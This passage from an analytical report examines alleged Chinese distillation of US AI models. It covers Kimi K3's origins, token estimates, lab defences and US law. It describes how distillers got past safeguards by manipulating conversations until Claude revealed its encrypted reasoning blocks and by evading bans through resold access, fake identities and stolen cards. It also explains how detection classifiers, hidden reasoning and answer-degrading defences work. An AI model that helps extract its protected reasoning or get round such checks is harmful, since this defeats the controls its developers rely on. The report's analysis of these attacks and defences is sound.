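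Very small sets of traces can also work. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it to only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%, one more correct answer than with the selected 1,000. The test had only 30 questions, so these differences are rough, but they suggest that a lab with a good selection method needs far fewer exchanges than Anthropic counted.

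A thousand solutions can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student model more likely knew the mathematics already and learned to work at greater length, check its steps and try again. Dacheng Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 17,000 traces, then on versions of those traces damaged in different ways. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered it severely, so the model was learning the structure of the reasoning more than its content.

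All these experiments used students much smaller than K3, and mostly tested them on problems with short answers that are easy to check. It is less clear whether traces help as much with hours of agentic programming. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the accused labs had harvested. This is the most relevant finding for current models, but Anthropic doesn't disclose the experiments' design or scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the uplift was or whether it would hold for a student as strong as K3.

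### What imitation fails to transfer

Scepticism about distillation goes back to 2023, when small companies were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that they had nearly matched it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters often preferred these models' answers to ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving they closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The paper concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation.

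That result is now mainly of historical interest because the student models were tiny by today's standards and the teacher model's outputs didn't include reasoning traces, which have proved much better training material than finished answers. But distillation still requires a base model that can learn from the teacher's outputs, and it helps least in training that base model.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Qwen model, than from DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on the tests. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem". He expects that Chinese labs have become good at it because they are short of chips. If so, a rival that obtained the same exchanges would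 not automatically improve its model as much.

An experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gives the accusers a good argument. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they let models attempt each problem many times. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on the first try, but with enough tries the base models solved more problems than the models trained this way. Distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not. This suggests that distillation can give a model new abilities, while reinforcement learning makes it more reliable at what it can already do.

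If this finding holds for today's models, the Zyphra engineer's account of what distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute is too simple. *ProRL* (2025), a paper by researchers at Nvidia, disputed the finding. The researchers ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and their model learned to solve problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

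### From exchanges to tokens

Labs measure other training data in tokens, so it is hard to compare with a count of exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies both ends of his range, and a much lower assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange, to the larger September counts.

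| Company and exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot, 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| Zhipu, 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |

The low figure is more realistic than it looks, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the 20 exchanges contain 210,000 tokens in total, or about 10,500 each, but only 20,000 of them are distinct, or 1,000 per exchange. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes the agencies' description of the campaigns as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". That also fits an average nearer 1,000 than 25,000, although it is too vague to settle the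 matter.

Moonshot trained the base model of Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The text of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to between 0.15% and 3.7% of that total. K3 is larger and was probably trained on more text, which would make the share smaller.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3, an open American model, and he says ten times as many would have been reasonable. Moonshot's exchanges would contain at least as many tokens as the Olmo 3 set if they were 1,000 tokens each, and more than eleven times as many at the middle estimate of 10,000 each. If Moonshot discarded nine-tenths of the text in the latter case, it would still have 23 billion tokens.

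The estimate probably overstates what went into K3. Some of the exchanges came after its release, and others will have been used for grading or cleaning, which left little text to train on. Still, it shows why people can disagree about the same numbers. Claude's text would be a tiny part of all the training text for a model like K3, but it could be most of what the model is trained to imitate in the stage that turns it into an assistant.

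A small share of the data can have a large effect in post-training. Post-training made up about 0.2% of DeepSeek V3's final training run, and the s1 paper reports changing a model's behavior with a thousand examples. Post-training examples affect how a model plans, uses tools and decides when to stop, which customers notice. Examples distilled from US models matter less if the lab could have got similar ones from its own models, paid experts or open-weight teachers such as R1.

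Lambert suggests that the exchanges can also be valued as a substitute for chips. Generating training text takes a lot of computing. The Olmo 3 team, which had far too few chips of its own, used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer and cloud credits to do this. A Chinese lab that buys answers from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips, and can keep its own for reinforcement learning and serving customers. On this view, distillation makes progress cheaper and faster, which would be very valuable to a lab under export controls even if it learned nothing from Claude that it couldn't have worked out alone.

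### Kimi K3 and the "core" of Chinese strategy

In a joint advisory, US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models to train K2 and K3. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

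"Core" could describe how much effort the companies put into distillation or how much of their models' ability comes from it. The agencies have some evidence of effort, since a company that maintains thousands of accounts and software to route requests between them clearly wants the answers, but they haven't published any measurement of how much distillation contributes to the models' ability. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's counts quantify the role of distillation in China's AI industry.

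Moonshot has published a good deal about where K3's ability comes from. In its launch announcement, it attributes K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to changes to the architecture, together with "refined training and data recipes". There are three main changes to the architecture, which genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes in detail:

- **Kimi Delta Attention.** In a standard model, each token is compared with every earlier one, so twice as much text means four times as much work. K3 replaces this in three-quarters of its attention layers with a running summary of fixed size. The work in those layers then grows only in proportion to the length of the text.
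- **Attention Residuals.** A model processes text through a stack of layers, 93 in K3's case, and information from the early ones normally fades on the way up. K3's later layers can retrieve the results of earlier blocks of layers directly.
- **A sparser mixture of experts.** K3 has 896 small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer that uses them, and sends each token to only 16. A new balancing method stops some experts from being overloaded while others sit idle.

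Only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token, according to Moonshot's technical report. K2 had 32 billion active parameters. Even with no more training text than K2, K3 would have taken about 3.3 times as much compute to train. Multiplied by the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to about eight times K2's training compute. An increase that large should produce a much better base model without any distillation from Claude.

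Some of the ideas in Moonshot's K3 came from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab. K3 uses a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2, and its balancing method improves on one from V3. Moonshot could take both from DeepSeek's published papers without using secret accounts.

Moonshot also used full distillation internally. During post-training it created nine specialist models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. It owned all nine, so it could use their complete probabilities. According to an outside developer's study notes on K3, ordinary fine-tuning came before this step. Claude's text would most easily have entered during that fine-tuning. Moonshot then improved the specialists through reinforcement learning, using software it built that created 51.2 million temporary computing environments, called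 sandboxes, across training and evaluation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation throughout the year's frontier models, much of it from a lab's own models.

This is strong evidence that K3 isn't mainly a copy of Claude, but weaker evidence that Moonshot didn't use Claude at all. A lab can fine-tune a model of any architecture on another model's text, so K3's original architecture doesn't rule out distillation, although Hu, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treats it as a refutation of the charge. The 2.5-fold gain is Moonshot's own figure, and the "data recipes" behind part of it could include distilled text.

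K3's test results don't show how much distillation contributed either. Moonshot admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". A model distilled from Claude might well end up slightly behind it, but so might a model built independently with fewer chips. A distilled model can even outperform the one it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of Opus, the larger model he believes Anthropic distilled it from.

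Lambert concluded in February that distillation from Claude was not "a crucial factor" in the Chinese labs' post-training, although he thought the amount of text could make a meaningful difference. He called the effect on DeepSeek negligible, but Anthropic has since reported much heavier use of Claude by DeepSeek, so that claim is out of date. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, and Moonshot's account of K3 supports it.

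The agencies' claim is therefore hard to accept, at least for Moonshot, if "core" means the main source of a model's ability. It may be more accurate for a company with weaker research or a smaller model. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Only the Chinese labs could do that for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results.

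### The delay to GLM-5.5

In October 2026, Anthropic said early results showed that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data after it strengthened its safeguards, according to EconoTimes. This was closer to a real-world test, because if Chinese labs depended heavily on Claude, their next models should have been weaker.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by November 26, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

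On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with two trillion to three trillion. If Z.ai is right, it made a large advance through engineering just as distillation was becoming harder. But Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.4 on traces collected in June and July, before the safeguards improved, so the model isn't clear evidence of progress without distillation.

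Other reasons for the delay are also plausible. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and training runs often go wrong when a lab makes a jump of that size. Z.ai may have been short of chips. It may also have wanted to improve the model before releasing it, since Moonshot had raised the standard for open weights with K3.1 Pro at the start of the month. The new American rule on overseas data centres is a less likely cause of the original delay, because it took effect only on November 19. The rule could still push the release into 2027, according to the person who mentioned the safeguards.

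The evidence that distillation mattered here comes from one anonymous person, who described a partial cause of the model's delay. The model was at most a few weeks late when Reuters reported this. That fits better with distillation speeding up Chinese labs than with those labs being unable to make progress without it. The same Reuters report suggests that chips matter more, since Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

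Moonshot seems to find distillation useful. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report described in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. It would hardly have looked for new models to distil if distillation didn't help, but the ease of the switch suggests that it didn't depend on Claude in particular.

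## Whether US labs can prevent distillation

American labs can make distillation slower and less rewarding, and by late 2026 they had some evidence that they were doing so. They can't stop it completely while they sell their models to the public, because every customer receives text that another lab could train on. Their best results have come from hiding their models' reasoning and showing only the answers. They have been much less successful at keeping out Chinese buyers.

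### Tighter security since R1

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI limited which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. These measures protect weights and research secrets from spies, but they do little against distillation, which uses the text that OpenAI sends to its customers.

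Anthropic tightened its checks on customers. It did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese-owned companies abroad could still buy access. On September 5, 2025, Anthropic barred any business more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. In April, it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

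Competing labs have also started to help each other against distillation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. On the same day, the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing that distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since worked together to block adversarial distillation. A distiller that spreads its requests over several companies may look like a minor customer to each of them, so they can see the whole campaign only by sharing information. But a customer whom one lab wrongly suspects could then lose access to other labs' models too.

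In their joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three actions to American AI companies:

- **Detect and mitigate.** Look for abnormal prompts, accounts and networks, including subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest and new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.
- **Alter responses.** Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less to them.
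- **Share intelligence.** Compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the marketplaces that pass requests between them.

Anthropic had been doing the first and third since at least February. The second is the most contentious because it means giving some customers worse answers without telling them.

### Detecting suspicious accounts and requests

Banning fraudulent accounts one at a time achieves little when a reseller has thousands of them. Anthropic therefore uses metadata and irregular activity to link accounts to each other and, if it can, to the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole group. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to an automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

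Some honest customers behave like distillers. A start-up might open an account and run its entire archive of documents through Claude on the first day, which is one of the patterns the agencies suggest watching for. Travellers and people who use a virtual private network can appear to be in the wrong country. Such customers can keep their accounts by passing an identity check, but they have to hand over a photo of their passport or driving licence.

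Labs also screen the text of requests and answers with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. Anthropic's classifiers look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and for the repetitive prompts that distillers use. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to other programs, because a model could leak its reasoning there.

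Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Most of the requests they flag could still be legitimate, because distillation may be a very small share of all traffic. Suppose that distillers send 1,000 out of a million requests, and that a classifier catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, it will block about 1,000 legitimate requests along with the 900 from distillers. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic can charge a customer for a blocked request even though the model returned nothing.

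### Hiding the reasoning

Labs have put much of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces. The simplest method is to show customers a summary instead of the full trace. OpenAI tested how much this helps by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei reports that students trained on the exact traces did better than those trained on summaries. Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, so that stolen transcripts are less useful.

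A model still needs its full reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic's API returns the reasoning to the customer in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request, which lets Claude continue the task.

Distillers got around the encryption by manipulating conversations until Claude, which can read its own thinking blocks, wrote out their contents. OpenAI found the same weakness. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, whose operators got the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

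Both companies responded by restricting changes to the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a thinking block is sent back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed and let Claude answer without it. OpenAI's API drops the reasoning automatically.

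Many legitimate developers edit earlier messages too. An agent that works for hours will run out of room for its conversation, so developers often replace the older messages with a summary. Others add reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic has built approved ways of doing these things, but developers must rewrite their software to use them. Until then, they can drop the blocks, but this can greatly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. Developers who don't edit earlier messages may save money, because the API can reuse text it has already processed.

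Anthropic introduced the restriction in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers everyone. On several of the latest models, a thinking block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue saved conversations after Anthropic bans an account, and it protects private information in leaked transcripts.

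O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an agent starts to go wrong, the mistake often appears first in its reasoning, and a customer who could read that reasoning might stop the agent before it deleted something important. The lab can still monitor the full trace, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do. Hiding the reasoning from customers is probably the largest drawback of the defences that work best, because it affects everyone who runs agents, not only those under suspicion.

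### Watermarks

A watermark helps a lab prove distillation after the fact. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and ordinary tokens at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens.

A watermark can survive distillation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Tom Sander and colleagues that a student model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked. Suppose the watermark favours half of all tokens at each step. About 50% of the tokens in an unrelated model's text should then be favoured ones. If the share in a suspected student's text were 51% over 100,000 tokens, it would be about six standard deviations above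 the level expected by chance.

A test like this could provide the kind of public evidence missing from the dispute over Kimi K3, because anyone can generate text from K3's weights. The accusing lab would need to have watermarked its answers before the distillation, and would have to let an independent tester use its key. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* notes that a watermark doesn't stop the student from learning, and that most designs slightly change the model's output for everyone. A distiller may also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers.

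### Making answers worse for training

Researchers have also tried to produce answers that are useful to read but bad to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions. If A is accuracy on a set of test questions, a successful defence needs:

A(student trained on normal traces) − A(student trained on altered traces) > δ

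A(teacher's normal output) − A(teacher's altered output) ≤ ε

Here δ is a large number and ε a small one. The student should lose a lot of accuracy and the teacher hardly any.

Antidistillation sampling tries to do this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The lab uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate Δ(v), the amount by which choosing token v would hurt a model trained on the text. In simplified form, it then replaces the teacher's usual probability p(v) with a new one:

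q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λ Δ(v))

When λ is zero, the teacher generates text normally. A higher λ favours tokens that are bad for students. For example, the teacher might give the right next step in a calculation a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%. If the second factor in the formula is four times as large for the wrong step, the two become equally likely. This makes the output worse for training a student, but it also means that ordinary customers get the wrong step half the time.

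*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested the method. At a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, leaving it worse than if it had never been distilled. Making the teacher's choices more random, with the same loss of teacher accuracy, barely hurt the student. So the method does harm students specifically, but no company could sell a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy. The altered text also often contained odd, recurring fragments that a customer would notice. Weaker settings reduce quality less for customers, but they also hinder distillation less.

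Other methods preserve the answer's meaning. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for comparing defences, includes a defence in which a second model paraphrases each response before the customer sees it. The student therefore learns from a noisier version of the teacher's style. A setting controls how freely the second model may restructure the text. Running this model adds cost and delay to every answer, and paraphrasing can introduce mistakes.

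*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a less expensive method that also targets style. It draws on a finding by Lippmann and Yang (2025) that distilled models improve at reasoning largely by copying how the teacher writes. When a detector flags a request, the system adds precomputed values to the model's internal calculations to change the style of the reasoning while keeping the final answer correct. If this works outside the laboratory, a customer flagged by mistake would get a strangely written but correct answer. The method would be less effective against a distiller that wanted only Claude's judgment of which of two answers was better, as Zhipu and Xiaomi sometimes did.

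### Customers suspected by mistake

An American lab that followed the agencies' second recommendation would alter answers only for suspected distillers, so most customers would notice nothing, but its detector could flag some customers wrongly. A customer whose request is refused can complain, try again or use another model, but one who receives a subtly worse answer has no reason to suspect it, and may put faulty code into a product or rely on a bad analysis. This risk was evident in some early proposals. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a 2020 method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that deliberately gave wrong predictions for inputs unlike those the model was built for, so a researcher with an unusual but honest question could have received a wrong answer.

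Hidden changes to a model can upset customers, as Anthropic found in June 2026. When it launched Fable 5, it announced safeguards that would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without notifying them. It expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. They were separate from its defences against distillation, which it said users would be able to see. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions like these. A day later he quoted an apology in which Anthropic called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should have visibility into its safeguards (Willison, June 11).

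Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way past it, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. The agencies prefer subtle changes for a similar reason, since a distiller that knows its data is bad will throw it away.

But the same agencies report that Chinese companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A lab that collects millions of answers can check a sample against known solutions, which a small business asking one question usually can't do. Hidden changes to answers may therefore fool wrongly suspected customers more often than distillers. A visible refusal, or a correct answer in an odd style, does less harm to customers flagged by mistake.

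### The market in resold access

Transfer stations complicate any defence based on knowing the customer. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large market that operates openly on shopping sites, code repositories and messaging apps. Its buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want to use Claude, companies that build it into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. She argues that American officials and labs have mistaken this market for a tool that a few Chinese labs built for distillation.

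A transfer station is a server outside China that takes a customer's request, forwards it to Anthropic as its own and passes back the reply. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs no foreign bank card. The usual price is about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Qian puts the typical discount at 70% to 90%.

Resellers can charge so little for three reasons, which Chinese developers call getting three meals from one fish. First, they pay less than the official price. They collect free trial credits, use discounts meant for students and companies, and split one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some use stolen cards, so the tokens cost them nothing.

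Second, some resellers charge for one model, such as Claude Opus, and supply a cheaper one, which they can do because the customer can't see which model answered. Researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, audited 17 such services and found that this was widespread. On a medical test, models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while Google's official service scored about 84%. A Chinese lab that buys training data this way may be getting its data from a much weaker model than it paid for.

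The third source of income is the logs, since every request and answer passes through the reseller's server. They include long programming sessions in which a person has checked that the final code works. Such records make good post-training data. Some Chinese developers say that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian could not verify how often resellers sell logs or to whom, although she found collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face with no clear origin. Anthropic's later report that SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind makes her suspicion more plausible.

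The logs are a by-product, so the market would continue even if every Chinese lab stopped distilling. It is also hard to break up. One group supplies accounts, another supplies phone numbers or payment cards, and another runs the servers. When Anthropic bans a set of accounts, the other groups keep operating and can replace the accounts within hours. Stricter identity checks have created work for people who fake documents or recruit strangers in poorer countries to pass the checks. Those strangers' faces and documents can later be used for other frauds. Transfer stations are illegal in China, but Qian says Beijing has little interest in closing them.

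In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) concludes from Qian's account that the US government can't do much about distillation. He is unimpressed by the White House's promises to share information, develop best practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. He writes that the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June probably stopped Chinese distillation of the model, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using it. He expects sellers to adapt to anything short of a ban, because "there is too much money to be made from AI right now". He finds direct action against particular companies more promising, but doubts that Washington would risk its wider relations with Beijing to take it.

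### Signs that the defences are working

Uren wrote in July 2026, when outside assessments were pessimistic. A month earlier, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had also judged the existing defences inadequate. The labs have since reported much better results.

On October 12, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. On November 20, OpenAI described its layered approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning from earlier requests in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

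Anthropic's reported 10- to 100-fold drop applies only to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A lab can still collect Claude's final answers, have Claude grade the work of the lab's own model, or ask Claude to write practice tasks. Anthropic, which calls the evidence early, can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the drop could come from distillers getting better at hiding.

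The exchanges that still get through may be useful for distillation. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. If the new defences had reduced these by the same proportion, between 230,000 and 2.3 million would have remained. The s1 experiment improved a small model's mathematics with 1,000 traces. A frontier model probably needs far more, especially for long programming tasks, but nobody has published how many.

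OpenAI's figure is an average over many attempts, but a distiller needs only a method that works repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.2%, a lab that tried 12,000 techniques, as one did on Claude, would find about 24 that worked. OpenAI could then detect their use and close the gaps, forcing the distiller to keep searching. This would make distillation harder but fall well short of preventing it.

Distillers can also switch to another model, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards spoiled its data and Moonshot did after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. Better defenses at one lab therefore protect the industry only if other labs match them, so the labs have a strong reason to share defensive techniques as well as the names of suspects.

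By contrast, Reuters' review of Chinese papers and patents, which the Deccan Chronicle carried on November 17, described China's use of distillation as still broadening. But the research papers it cites with dates were published between November 2024 and February 2026, before the new defences, so they can't show whether those defences have failed. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source blamed partly on stronger safeguards, is more recent but just as inconclusive.

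Uren and the labs can both be right, because Uren's argument is about access, while the labs' figures are about how much reasoning a customer can extract after gaining it. Nothing reported since July suggests that Chinese customers have trouble buying Claude. But summaries and encrypted reasoning work the same way for every customer, so they don't depend on identifying the fraudulent ones.

US labs' defences are weaker against distillation from bought transcripts of customers' conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks. These conversations come from customers doing ordinary work, so they lack the repetitive prompts that reveal a distillation campaign. The reasoning in newer transcripts will be summarised or encrypted, but the buyer still gets the finished code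 and the customer's corrections.

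## Whether distilling a rival's model is wrong, and what the law says

Training a model on a rival's outputs is probably legal in the United States, but some of the ways Chinese labs allegedly obtained those outputs probably are not. Officials who call the whole practice theft and defenders who call all of it normal both fail to distinguish the training from how the labs got the outputs. Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how a lab got access to the model it distilled and what limits applied to that access.

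Much of the law on distillation is untested. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* describes a "haze of uncertainty" around the practice. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told the New York Times in June 2026 that it was unclear whether the alleged distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

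### Four possible wrongs

The accusations against Chinese labs combine four kinds of conduct, which harm different people.

| Possible wrong | Alleged conduct | Main victims |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of use | Training competing models on Claude's answers; using Claude from China | The American lab |
| Fraud in gaining access | False identities, stolen cards, new accounts after a ban | The lab and the cardholders |
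| Taking protected property | Extracting reasoning traces that the lab hides | The lab |
| Misusing customers' data | Forwarding Kimi users' requests to Claude; replaying Xiaomi users' sessions; buying transcripts | The customers |

A start-up that buys Claude under its own name and trains on the answers does at most the first of these. A lab that only buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms or opened a false account, but it may be using conversations that were sold without the users' knowledge.

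### Contract

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) compares the clauses that AI developers use to forbid customers from training competing models. OpenAI's clause covers models that compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft's forbids using Copilot's data to improve any other AI service. Meta barred people from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, but dropped the ban with Llama 3.1.

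A customer who clicks to accept such terms has usually made a valid contract. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce this part of it, because federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that would give someone the equivalent of a copyright. The lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs, but it didn't own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of use. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim on this ground. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same, since AI companies probably don't own the outputs they want to control.

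Other courts are more willing to enforce contracts. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago let a company enforce a licence that barred commercial use of its database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Judge William Alsup took the opposite approach in 2024 in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. He ruled that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts, because X was trying to build "its own private copyright system". The outcome of a distillation case could therefore depend on where the lab sued.

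Even an enforceable clause binds only the customer who accepted it. If a Chinese lab buys access to Claude through a transfer station, the reseller is the customer who accepted the terms. Anthropic might be able to sue a lab that directed the reseller, but it would have to prove that the lab did so. It would also have to show how much money it lost. That depends partly on how much distillation improved the lab's model, which nobody has measured.

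Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms. Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it made its first distillation accusations in February 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026). Henderson and Lemley suggest that American labs may be cautious because they scrape websites themselves, sometimes against those sites' terms, and a victory over a distiller could help the websites sue the labs.

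### Copyright

Copyright is the weakest legal claim against distillation. US law protects only work with a human author, and Claude's answers mostly have none. If a customer's prompt is creative enough to be protected, the customer owns that contribution, not Anthropic. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone generally doesn't make the output protectable. It also rejected arguments that foreign distillation required a change in the law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. Shen reports that AI experts raised the same point about copyright in outputs when US officials accused Moonshot of theft.

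A developer may own copyright in the software that runs its model, but a distiller never sees that software. American courts have allowed companies to go further than distillers do. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites cases in which Accolade and Connectix reverse-engineered Sega's and Sony's game consoles. The courts permitted this because the companies wanted to learn how the consoles worked, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation.

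### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's ordinary answers fit this definition poorly because anyone with an account can get them. Federal law also permits reverse engineering. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* gives the labs' best response, which is that distillation captures the reasoning and learned patterns behind the product, and these cost billions of dollars to develop.

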